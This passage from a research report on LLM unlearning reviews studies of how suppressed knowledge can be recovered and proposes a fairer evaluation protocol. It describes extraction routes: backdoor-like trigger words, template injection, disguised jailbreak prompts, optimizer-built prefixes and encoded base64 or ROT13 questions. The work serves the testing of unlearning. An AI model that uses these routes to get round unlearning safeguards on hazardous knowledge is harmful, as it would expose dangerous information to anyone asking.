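| Tokens of the answer | Holds | Fails | Holds if the answer is plain |

Real suppression probably mixes all four. But if a model answers when it decodes the question silently and fails once it has written the question out, that would be strong evidence that the name or the template triggers the suppression.

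### Evidence for names and templates

A single word can be enough to disrupt an unlearned model. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B and then gave it general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In each question they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set, which shouldn't affect a model that knows the right answer. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19% after unlearning with RMU. After NPO it fell by 28% or 51%, depending on how the training protected other knowledge.

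Dang and colleagues compare forget-set words to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a chosen phrase. On their account, unlearning trains the model to go wrong when a forget-set word appears, which hides the knowledge without erasing it. An encoded question would lack that trigger. But their experiment added forget-set words to harmless questions, so it shows only that such a word is enough to disrupt the model. It does not show whether the knowledge comes back when an encoding removes the word from a forbidden question.

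Pal and colleagues also extracted keywords from the forget sets of WMDP and of MUSE, a benchmark built from Harry Potter books and news articles, and found that the keywords alone accounted for much of the unlearning.

In TOFU, a question's template seems to matter more than the person it asks about. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines why unlearned models recover forgotten facts after further training on harmless text. The researchers made Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on one of two sets. The first contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. In one comparison, training on the first set brought back none of the forgotten names at any of four checkpoints, while training on the second brought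 back 20% of them after 11 steps and 80% after 23.

To find out why, they divided each answer into two kinds of token. One answer opens with "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", gives the date of birth, and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The name at the end is the keyword and the rest is the template. They then tracked the ratio

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}},$$

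where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log probability of the tokens of that kind. A higher value means that the model finds them less likely. The ratio kept rising during unlearning, so training was suppressing the standard phrasing more than the names. Every example contained nearly the same phrasing, and each one pushed it down again.

Their template-injection test checked this directly. They asked the unlearned model the original question and supplied the start of the answer, up to and including the word "is". The model then completed the correct name about 90% of the time, even at stages of unlearning where the plain question no longer produced it. The supplied text mostly restated the question, and nobody could guess a full invented name from a birthplace and a date, so the names must have come from the model's weights. The effect was large, though the test covered only ten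 authors.

This is the most direct evidence that suppression can miss a fact when the surrounding text changes. The test was in plain English, so applying its result to encodings is again an inference. Neither an answer in ROT13 nor a one-word answer would contain the suppressed English opening, so the model might reveal the fact in both cases, but in the second the encoding would not be the reason.

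Yoon and colleagues propose varying the forget set. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in a different style. One version began "Back on June 30, 1975, a writer with expertise in geology", mentioned the birthplace, and then asked for the name. They used these versions to unlearn the same facts. Template injection now recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. The loss ratio settled near 1, which means training suppressed the names about as much as the phrasing. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, partly because it needed fewer steps to forget. Its average score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

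All the rewritten questions were in ordinary spelling, so the varied forget set didn't teach the model anything about ciphers. It could still help with encoded questions indirectly, because it shifts suppression from the template to the name in the answer. That should make a plain answer harder to obtain however the question is written. The shift would do less to prevent an encoded answer, which doesn't contain the name's usual tokens.

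Robustness to paraphrase is weak evidence of robustness to respelling, even when the paraphrases look very different on the page. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The leetspeak version of the Harry Potter question changes 13 of 40 characters, so it scores about 0.68 against the original. The rewritten TOFU questions averaged 0.22 against name questions in the original style. Leetspeak is therefore a much smaller change than paraphrase by this measure, but a tokenizer breaks leetspeak into fragments while leaving most words of a paraphrase whole.

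Developers are starting to test beyond their own templates. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) warns that a method can look more robust than it is when tested on question types its designers defined. To test the paper's own method, a small model that hadn't seen the templates wrote 736 free-form questions about 184 TOFU facts. A harder set kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so a failure on those couldn't come from a question that never worked.

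Pal and colleagues attribute suppression to distinctive words, while Yoon and colleagues found that it was tied mostly to standard phrasing. These findings seem inconsistent, but the difference may come from the forget sets. Articles on biology repeat technical terms in sentences of many shapes, whereas TOFU's name questions repeat one sentence with the names changed. Suppression may attach to whatever recurs most often. Encoding a question changes the tokens of both its keywords and its phrasing, so on either account a question that the model decodes without writing it out should escape at least some of the suppression.

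Yoon and colleagues also tried to separate the two explanations on WMDP, with less success. They unlearned biology articles by gradient ascent and found that the model did worse on ordinary questions about them. The suppression had carried over from the articles to questions, although gradient ascent can damage a model generally. Training on the articles' sentences with the key facts replaced by nonsense then restored almost all of the lost performance. The researchers attribute this recovery to sentence structure, but the altered sentences still contained terms such as "ACE", the enzyme the articles were about, so familiar names could have contributed.

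### How the model first learned the fact

Suppression also depends on the text the model learned the fact from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied that text but kept the facts the same. ("Encoding" here means the wording of the training text, not a cipher.) One of their datasets held 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who was whose father. They trained models on different versions of it, then tried to make each model forget 100 of the facts.

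They tested two unlearning methods. One was gradient ascent. The other, the task vector, trains a copy of the model heavily on the facts to be forgotten and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight changes from the original. As they increased the strength of unlearning, they tracked $u$, the model's score on the facts it should forget, and $r$, its score on the facts it should keep. Both are fractions of the starting score. Their summary measure is the area under the curve of $r$ against $u$:

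$$A = \int_0^1 r \, du.$$

If the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, $r = u$ and $A = 0.5$. If it loses only the facts it should forget, $A = 1$. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| How the training text stated the facts | Gradient ascent, one wording in the forget set | Task vector, one wording | Task vector, three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact in one wording | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
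| Facts to forget in three wordings, the rest in one | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Facts to keep in three wordings, the rest in one | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Every fact in three wordings | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Facts mixed together in paragraphs | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Facts learned in several wordings were harder to remove when the rest of the training text had only one wording per fact. Facts woven into paragraphs with others were the hardest, and gradient ascent had no selective effect on them. Knowledge from pretraining is usually of this kind. A model has read about Ron and Hermione in novels, reviews, forum posts and encyclopedia articles, nearly always alongside other facts. Success on TOFU, where the training text states each fact in a single question and answer, may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge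 of Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues tested only facts they had added by further training and left pretraining to future work.

The last two columns independently test whether varying the forget set helps. In every row, the task vector did better with three wordings in the forget set than with one, by as much as 0.10. On an expanded version of TOFU, the gain was at most 0.01. The size of the gain depended on the data and the method.

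Wu and colleagues trained one model on three wordings of every fact and another on only one. Before any unlearning, the first model gave the right completion of an unfamiliar sentence an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for the second. They suggest that varied text leads a model to store a fact in a more structured way, less bound to any one sentence. Unlearning could then act on the stored fact and affect answers to any question about it, including an encoded one, but they tested only plain sentences.

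### When the model understands the cipher

If suppression acts on an internal representation, its effect on encoded questions depends on whether a decoded text produces the same representation as a plain one. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It studied the use of probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for harmful biology. It enciphered the requests with five methods that are rare in pretraining text, including a randomly shuffled alphabet.

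Before the model learned the ciphers, the probes scored 57% to 67% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The researchers then trained the model to read each cipher, using encoded conversations and worked examples, and the scores rose to between 96% and 99%. Once the model could read a request, its activations again contained the signal that the existing probes detect.

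If suppression responds to the same signal as a probe, it should also return once the model can read the cipher. Models that decode better would then be suppressed more reliably, the reverse of the pattern that Wei and colleagues found for refusals. A model that decodes poorly would fail to answer because it did not understand the question. Only a model in between, which understands enough to recall the fact but reaches it by an unusual internal path, might leak.

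There are three reasons to be cautious about this. A probe for harmful biology needs only a broad sense of the topic, whereas forgetting Ron requires a particular fact. The extra training may also have pulled the enciphered text towards the model's representation of English. Finally, the signal has to appear early enough for RMU to act on it. Dang and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. In the ROT13-writing model of Fang and Marks, English words showed most clearly around layer 58 of 80, much deeper in the network. The two depths aren't strictly comparable, because that model was writing a cipher rather than reading one, and the method used tends to pick up words that are close to being output. Still, they make it plausible that RMU could act before the model has finished decoding.

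### The argument from similar answers

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reason to expect unlearning to still work when a question is encoded. People can disguise a harmful question in countless ways, but the answers they want are similar. Refusal training has to teach the model to recognise every disguise, while unlearning only has to make those answers unlikely.

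They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful questions and no disguised prompts in training. Some models learned only to refuse. Others went through unlearning, either with RMU or with a method called Safe Unlearning, which combines a penalty like NPO's with some refusal training. The researchers then asked 100 new harmful questions in several disguised forms. The table shows how often Llama gave a harmful answer:

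| Training | Ten handwritten disguises | Disguises refined by another AI model | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 67.8% | 80% | 87% |
| Refusals only | 54.3% | 69% | 88% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 15% | 0% |

Refusal training barely helped, while unlearning blocked nearly everything, including answers to questions outside its training data. Mistral showed the same pattern less clearly. The refined disguises still worked 52% of the time after RMU and 26% after Safe Unlearning. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests, such as a persuasive article on a false claim. These requests have endless possible answers, so there is no single body of text to unlearn.

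Zhang and colleagues also plotted the models' activations. Plain harmful questions sat close together, and disguising them moved them to new regions, which explains why refusals didn't carry over. Harmful answers formed one group, apart from harmless ones. The researchers removed the questions before recording the activations for the answers, to make sure the questions weren't causing this grouping.

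The third column of results seems to contradict the template-injection test, where supplying the opening of an answer recovered 90% of the names in TOFU. Here it recovered no harmful instructions. The most likely reason is that a TOFU answer is a stock sentence with a name at the end, and unlearning mainly suppressed the stock sentence. A set of instructions runs to many sentences, and unlearning lowered the probability of harmful steps throughout.

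By this argument, a question in base64 is just another disguise. If the model decodes it and starts to answer in plain English, it still has to produce the words that unlearning made unlikely. The argument is strongest for long answers with a distinctive vocabulary, and for methods that train directly on the answers, as all of these did. However, the ten handwritten disguises were all in readable text. They used role play, a pretended developer mode, unusual response formats and questions split into parts, so extending the result to base64 or ROT13 is an inference.

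Short factual answers are a harder case. A model that has forgotten Harry Potter's friends still needs to be able to write "Ron" when someone asks about another Ron, so the suppression has to depend on the question. Zhang and colleagues found some of this dependence even with long answers. After Safe Unlearning, the opening word "Here" became extremely unlikely after a harmful question but kept a probability of about 93% after a question on business etiquette in Japan. A question in cipher may lack the cues that trigger the suppression. But unlearning can suppress an invented name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti in every context, because the model has no other use for it.

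Some of the protection may also come from the model refusing more readily. Safe Unlearning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding questions from 4% to nearly 30%. These refusals depend on alarming wording, so they could fail on encoded text for the reasons Wei and colleagues gave.

An encoded answer undermines the argument more directly, because it no longer looks like the plain-English answer. A recipe in base64 shares almost no tokens with the same recipe in English, so training that lowered the probability of the English words may not have changed the probability of the base64 strings. The outcome depends on where in the model the suppression acts, which the training objective does not determine. If unlearning damaged recall of the fact, the model has nothing to encode, but if it only made certain words unlikely at the output, the model may still recall the fact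 and write it in base64.

Asking for an answer in cipher avoids the suppressed words only if the model encodes the answer as it writes. A model that first drafts the answer in English, or writes a program to encode it, still has to write those words in plain text. Direct encoding is also harder than decoding, so the small models common in unlearning research may give unreadable answers when asked to reply in cipher, whether or not they still have the knowledge.

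## How to tell recovered knowledge from failed decoding

An unlearned model that answers only 8% of questions in ROT13 may have lost the knowledge, or it may be unable to read ROT13. One that answers 60% may still have the knowledge, or the questions may be easy to guess. To tell these explanations apart, testers need scores from other models and on other questions.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran into both problems with translations rather than encodings. They taught Llama-3.2-3B the facts in TOFU, made four unlearned versions with different methods, and translated 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget into seven languages. Only 2.95% of the replies leaked the answer, and none did in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, while English prompts designed to extract the answers succeeded 73% to 84% of the time. The suppression may have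 carried over to the other languages, or the original model, which learned the facts in English, may have been unable to answer in them either. Gupta and colleagues don't report its score on the translated questions. If it would also have failed in Hindi, the unlearned models' failure in Hindi is not evidence of unlearning.

Some of the successful English prompts asked for facts that a model could guess. One asked for the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the model answered Kuwait City. Another asked for the author's gender. A model with no training on this author would probably get both right.

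### Four scores and a baseline

The test needs at least four scores, one for each of the original and unlearned models on plain and encoded versions of the same questions. The original model's plain score shows whether the knowledge was there before unlearning. The unlearned model's plain score shows how well the knowledge is suppressed in ordinary use. The original model's encoded score shows how much of its knowledge is still accessible when it must also decode the questions, which makes it the fair comparison for the unlearned model's encoded score.

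Testers need to make this comparison separately for each encoding, because a change of spelling can lower the original model's score too. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested forgotten facts in 174 combinations of language and script. Before any unlearning, one of their models gave the right answer to a Hindi question a probability of 0.984 when the question was in Hindi script and 0.538 when it was in Latin letters. A probability of 0.5 after unlearning would therefore be a large drop for the Hindi script but almost no change for the Latin letters.

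The baseline comes from a reference model, which never trained on the forget set. Write $U$, $O$ and $G$ for the scores of the unlearned, original and reference models on the encoded questions. Adjusted recovery is

$$\frac{U - G}{O - G}.$$

It is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the reference model, and 1 if unlearning made no difference to how much knowledge the encoded questions can recover. The name is this report's own, and the metric is not standard. Skow and colleagues use the same formula under the name "oracle normalized residual access", but they apply it to languages and use the average probability of the correct answer instead of the share of questions answered correctly.

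Here is an invented example, with the same calculation applied to the plain questions for comparison:

| | Plain questions | Encoded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 50% |
| Unlearned model | 10% | 30% |
| Reference model | 5% | 5% |
| Adjusted recovery | (10 − 5) / (80 − 5) ≈ 7% | (30 − 5) / (50 − 5) ≈ 56% |

The unlearned model shows about 7% of the original model's knowledge on plain questions and about 56% on encoded ones. Encoding alone lowers the original model's score from 80% to 50%, so a tester who compared the unlearned model's 30% on encoded questions with the original's 80% on plain ones would wrongly conclude that most of the knowledge had gone. If the suppression worked as well on encoded questions as on plain ones, the unlearned model would score only about 8% on the encoded ones.

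The original model failed on half of the encoded questions, so the test provides little evidence about the facts those questions cover. The 56% is therefore not the share of facts that remain in the weights.

The figure is also imprecise. With 200 questions, and treating the three scores as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 72%. The formula becomes useless when the original model can barely decode the questions. If the original model gets 8 out of 100 encoded questions right, the unlearned model 7 and the reference model 5, adjusted recovery is 67%, but one more wrong answer from the unlearned model would halve it.

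A minimum score for the original model prevents this. Skow and colleagues count a language as accessible enough only if the original model gives correct answers an average probability of at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 more than it did before it learned the facts. When the question and answer were both in a language other than the one used to teach the facts, only 54% of languages qualified, and 30% for Llama models. A similar rule for ciphers would probably exclude many of the small models common in unlearning research.

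Individual questions can give clearer evidence than averages. The best evidence of recovery is a question that the original model answers in both plain text and cipher, the unlearned model answers only in cipher, and the reference model cannot answer in either. Many such questions would be hard to explain by guessing or by the cipher version being easier.

### Checking that the unlearned model can still decode

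Adjusted recovery assumes that the unlearned model decodes as well as the original. Encoded retain-set questions test this assumption. If the original model gets 50% of them right and the unlearned model only 25%, unlearning has damaged more than the targeted knowledge, and a low score on encoded forget-set questions may result from that broader damage.

The choice of retain questions matters. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made models forget topics such as the Challenger disaster, then asked about harmless facts that resembled those topics. One forget-set question was how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. One control had the same form (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres), and another shared a key word (the depth of Challenger Deep, part of the Mariana Trench).

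One experiment used gradient ascent plus ordinary training on a retain set to unlearn the disaster from Llama-3.2-3B. The model's score fell from 36% to 6% on questions with the same form and from 70% to 42% on questions with the same words. It fell less on general knowledge, from 86% to 64%.

They also asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After NPO the model answered C, and after RMU it repeated the word "Answer". This is a single example, but a model that can't identify the letters in a name it was trained to forget may also be unable to decode that name from a cipher.

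Unlearning can severely damage a model's handling of text close to the forget set, even when its handling of general text seems unaffected. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. After RMU was used to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity did not change on general text, but it rose about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields and about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text. Encoded retain questions should therefore include some from the same field as the forget set.

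The tester can check decoding more directly by giving the unlearned model an encoded question and asking it to write out the plain text without answering. The tester should do this in a separate conversation, because the decoded question could trigger the suppression again. Names and numbers should be checked separately, since models often get them wrong.

The decoding test should cover both forget-set and retain questions. If the original model decodes both kinds but the unlearned model decodes only the retain questions, unlearning has probably affected how the model reads or writes the forbidden names. In that case, its failure to answer doesn't show whether it can still recall the facts. If the unlearned model decodes the forget-set questions well but still cannot answer them, that is better evidence that the suppression also works on encoded questions, or that the knowledge is gone.

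### What the reference model gets right

The reference model scored 5% in the invented example, but a real one may score much higher. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the prompts that extracted answers worked 87.5% of the time on the original model and 72.8% of the time on the most resistant unlearned model. Adjusted recovery would be 83% if a reference model scored zero, but only 47% if it scored 60%, perhaps because many answers were guessable. Gupta and colleagues did not run the prompts on a reference model, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

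Training on the retain set can make forget-set questions easier to guess. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about the authors it was tested on. This is probably because the answers share patterns across authors. The reference model therefore needs the same retain-set training as the original model, or $G$ will be too low.

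Some questions also contain part of their own answer. One of Gupta and colleagues' questions mentioned an author's LGBTQ+ identity and asked how it influenced the author's work. The model replied that the author explored identity and inclusivity, which anyone could have guessed from the question, and the human annotator counted this as partial leakage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, avoid this by defining leakage as information that a reader could not infer from the question alone. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) also excludes any fact already in the question.

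For Harry Potter or hazardous biology, hardly anyone can train a true reference model. Testers can approximate one with a similar model whose training ended before the facts appeared, if one exists. For four-option multiple-choice questions, they can at least use the 25% accuracy expected from blind guessing as a baseline, although a model that knows nothing about the subject can sometimes score higher by ruling out implausible options.

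### Whether the prompt itself can carry the answer

Some attacks on unlearned models use an optimizer, a program that tries many strings of text and keeps those that make the model more likely to answer. Enhanced GCG, for example, builds a 100-token string to put in front of every question. Earlier researchers built such a string from fewer than ten examples, and it raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues asked whether the string could have supplied the answers.

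They counted the information in bits. Each of the 100 tokens comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Naming one of four options takes 2 bits. For 55% of about 1,300 questions, that makes

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string could therefore hold enough information to specify the answers. The requirement is even lower because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would be enough for 55% accuracy. But these figures are only capacities, and they do not show that an optimizer can pack answers into a string or that a model can read them out.

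Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy to build a string from seven questions. When they put the string in front of the questions for the ordinary model, without this training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the memorising copy, or it may have made the model better at multiple choice in general. The gain could not have been the return of suppressed knowledge, because the ordinary model had not unlearned anything.

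Prompts written by another AI model can also contain clues or partial answers. Diamant and colleagues tried an attack called PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, but dropped it because this happened often.

A fixed encoding cannot add information in this way, because the encoded question contains only what the plain one does. If $E$ is a reversible rule that the tester chose without looking at the answers, then

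$$H(A \mid E(Q)) = H(A \mid Q),$$

where $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ for someone who has the question $Q$. Base64 meets this condition for any question.

The tester's choice of encoding can still leak information about the answer. Trying 16 encodings and keeping the best one for each question can add up to 4 bits per question, enough to single out one of 16 possible answers. A substitution cipher's key can hold far more, about 88 bits. If an optimizer searched for the key that produced the right answer, the test would have the same weakness as Enhanced GCG. Leetspeak also gives the tester some choice of which letters to replace. Testers can avoid the problem by fixing the encoding rule in advance, or by choosing it on one set of questions and testing it on another.

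Instructions around the encoded question need the same care because they can also give information away. A worked example with "Ron" as its plain text reveals something about Harry Potter, and so does asking for a three-letter name, but a letter key does not. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. That budget can be zero for a fixed encoding with neutral instructions.

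### Answers left in cipher

Many unlearning tests score replies by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer in the same order. If a model is asked to name Harry Potter's friends and replies "Eba naq Urezvbar", which is "Ron and Hermione" in ROT13, it would score zero because the reply shares no words with the plain answer. The score would wrongly suggest that the model had forgotten them.

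Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, measured this error in a multilingual test. They taught Qwen2-7B facts about invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then unlearned some of the facts in English only. The model started answering nearly every question in Chinese. On forget-set questions in the other four languages, word overlap with the correct answers was 0.00, but ChatGPT judged between 36% and 64% of the answers correct when asked to compare their meaning.

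Encoded retain questions would help reveal such an error. In those four languages, the Qwen2 model's overlap scores were also close to zero for facts it was supposed to keep, although ChatGPT judged at least 90% of the answers correct. Hwang and colleagues suggest that unlearning made the English words less probable but left Chinese words with the same meaning available. It might leave answers in cipher available in the same way.

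Testers should decode every reply with a program before scoring it. They should also keep the raw text, because a person may still recognise part of an answer that the program cannot fully decode.

### Multiple choice by letter or by text

A multiple-choice score can come from the probability of the letters A to D, the probability of each answer's text, or what the model writes, and these methods can give very different results. When Feng and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with Enhanced GCG, it scored 53.9% on WMDP biology by letter and 26.3% by the text of the answers. Depending on the scoring method, a tester could report either near-complete recovery or almost none.

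If the question is in cipher but the options are in plain English, a model may choose the most plausible option without decoding the question, so the reference model must be given the same layout. Encoded answer letters can also be ambiguous. With a shift of one, A becomes B, so a reply of "B" could mean option B or an encoded A. ROT13 avoids this because it turns A, B, C and D into N, O, P and Q.

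Scoring a model by the probabilities of the answer letters can also make a broken model look ignorant. By this measure, Zephyr-7B seemed to be guessing at random on WMDP biology after the original form of RMU. Kim and colleagues applied RMU to the same model and scored its written replies instead. Before unlearning, 97.25% of its replies named one of the options. Afterwards only 7.46% did, and 1.89% of all replies were correct. A model that lacked the knowledge but followed the instructions would have got about a quarter right by guessing.

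### Broken models that look forgetful

Incoherent text rarely contains the right answer, so a badly damaged model can get an excellent unlearning score. In *ShadowBench* (2026), gradient ascent cut Llama-3-8B's overlap with forget-set answers from 0.288 to 0.099. The model's perplexity on those answers rose from 2.5 to about 48 billion, and its accuracy on a sanity check fell from 100% to 48%.

A nonsensical answer does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave nonsensical answers when asked for people's postcodes and earned a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes by restricting which outputs the model could choose from, because it still ranked the right characters highly among the allowed ones.

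Testers can reduce this confusion by scoring the quality of the text as well as its content. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses an AI model to grade replies on fluency and on how far their meaning is from the forgotten answer. When comparing methods, testers can also stop each method at the same level of forgetting on plain questions. Skow and colleagues use the first version of a model that has closed 95% of the gap to the reference model in the language used for unlearning. Otherwise, a method could score well in other languages by continuing to unlearn until the model produced gibberish.

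Adjusted recovery can reveal this kind of damage. In Skow and colleagues' tests, one form of gradient ascent removed 110.5% of the gap when the question and answer were in a new language, so the unlearned models assigned correct answers lower probability than models that had never learned the facts. That would be a recovery of about −10% in the formula above. A clearly negative value suggests that training has pushed the model away from the right answers or damaged it more broadly.

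### Worst-case scores

Someone trying to extract a fact needs only one successful question, so many researchers ask each question in several ways and count the fact as remembered if any version works. But more versions also mean more chances for a lucky guess. If each of $k$ versions has an independent chance $g$ of a correct guess, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-g)^k.$$

With $g = 5\%$, this is 54% for 15 versions. A model often makes the same guess however the question is worded, so its guesses are not independent and the actual increase will usually be smaller.

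Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used 15 paraphrases of each question, with and without unrelated questions and answers before it. Worst-case scoring raised accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% for unlearned models, but also by 31% for the original model, which had unlearned nothing. Much of the increase may therefore be unrelated to suppression.

The original, unlearned and reference models therefore all need the same number of versions and attempts. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) does this when it samples answers to TOFU questions repeatedly and compares the leaks with those of a model retrained without the forget set. Retain questions also need the same treatment as forget-set questions. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores forget-set questions by the worst case but retain questions by the average, because a paraphrase can lead to a different but equally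 valid answer. That may be reasonable for judging a method, but equal scores on the two sets would not mean equal knowledge.

### Unreliable judges

Many tests now use a language model as a judge to compare each reply with the correct answer. A good judge recognises paraphrases that word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L miss. Singh and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Flash against human labels for 360 questions and found almost complete agreement, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly with the labels.

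Other judges are less reliable. Gupta and colleagues used one that scores replies from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. A human annotator agreed with its verdict in 7 of 10 cases. In one of the mistakes, the unlearned model said an invented author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave this false answer 0.739. Another reply stated the right fact but got 0.190, just below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten cases by hand and used one annotator, so the audit shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes but not how often it makes them.

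Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may make the same mistakes. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 94% of 100 replies. People also disagree sometimes. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?*, two annotators assisted by GPT-5.6 agreed on 93% of 4,000 decisions about whether a reply contained a given fact.

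Judge errors do not always distort adjusted recovery. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. A true score of $x$ then becomes

$$x(1-m) + (1-x)f = f + x(1-m-f).$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same for all three models, the subtractions remove the added $f$ and the division cancels the factor $1-m-f$, so adjusted recovery stays the same.

Error rates probably differ between models. An unlearned model may invent a fluent answer of the right kind, as it did for the author's parents, and a judge may accept such answers more often than refusals or nonsense. Testers should check a random sample of replies from each model by hand. They should also decode the replies before the judge scores them, so that the judge's skill with ciphers doesn't affect the score. Questions with short, definite answers make all of this easier.

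### Which recoveries count as a failure

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning has to withstand encoded questions. The answer depends on the threat model, which specifies who might try to extract the knowledge and how.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, deliberately use a weak test to show that unlearning fails even under easy conditions. They require unlearning to hold only when people ask ordinary questions in the benchmark's own language. They exclude prompts made by an optimizer, attacks that need access to the weights, and questions "not coherent in any natural language", including those with altered characters, so leetspeak and ciphers would fall outside their test. They do not argue that recovering knowledge in these ways is harmless, and they support stronger tests for methods that pass the weak ones.

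Diamant and colleagues take the opposite position in WMDP++, their extension of WMDP, arguing that no method should be able to recover what a model has truly unlearned. Singh and colleagues also expect the model to fail whatever the format of the question, and point out that privacy law can require that nobody can recover the information. Taken literally, "no method" is too strong, because a prompt that contains the answer can make any model repeat it. Diamant and colleagues recognise this in practice, since they rejected PAIR for leaking clues. Their standard makes sense for methods that add no knowledge, such as a fixed encoding.

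*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes between a model that appears to forget under a particular test and information that stays out of reach under a stated family of access methods. A developer could then claim resistance to paraphrases and translations without claiming resistance to ciphers. The paper also considers the objection that a fixed test is a practical standard when broader testing takes too many resources. Encoded questions take little work to prepare, though, because a short program can convert a whole benchmark to base64. Most of the extra work is in running the models and controls.

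Thaker and colleagues exclude altered characters along with optimizer attacks, but the two require very different resources. Enhanced GCG needs the model's weights and considerable computation, while anyone can encode a question with a free website and send it to a chatbot. For knowledge of biological weapons, a threat model that excludes such an easy method would be hard to defend. A publisher that wants to stop a chatbot from quoting song lyrics to ordinary users may have less reason to care if the lyrics come back only in base64.

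## What happens when unlearned models get respelled or encoded questions

Researchers have hardly tested unlearned models on respelled or encoded questions. A brief search found no experiments that gave an unlearned model questions in base64, ROT13 or any other cipher, or that asked one to answer in a cipher. Wei and colleagues' base64 results don't show how unlearned models would respond, because the models they tested had only learned to refuse. The closest evidence comes from one study that respelled questions in leetspeak and random capitals, and from several that reworded questions without changing the spelling.

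### The SUITE benchmark

The respelled questions are part of SUITE, a benchmark that Peleg and colleagues released in July 2026. It covers 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. One percentage point in the overall results is therefore one of the 100 facts.

SUITE tests each fact with three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"). A reversed question gives the fact and asks for the topic ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"). An indirect question identifies the topic by context rather than by name, for example as a disaster in January 1986. Each question also comes as ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. If any wording elicits the fact, it counts as retained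 under SUITE's rules.

Peleg and colleagues unlearned the topics from Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, either one after another or all together. They compared five methods:

- GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- NPO works as described earlier, with training on the retain set added.
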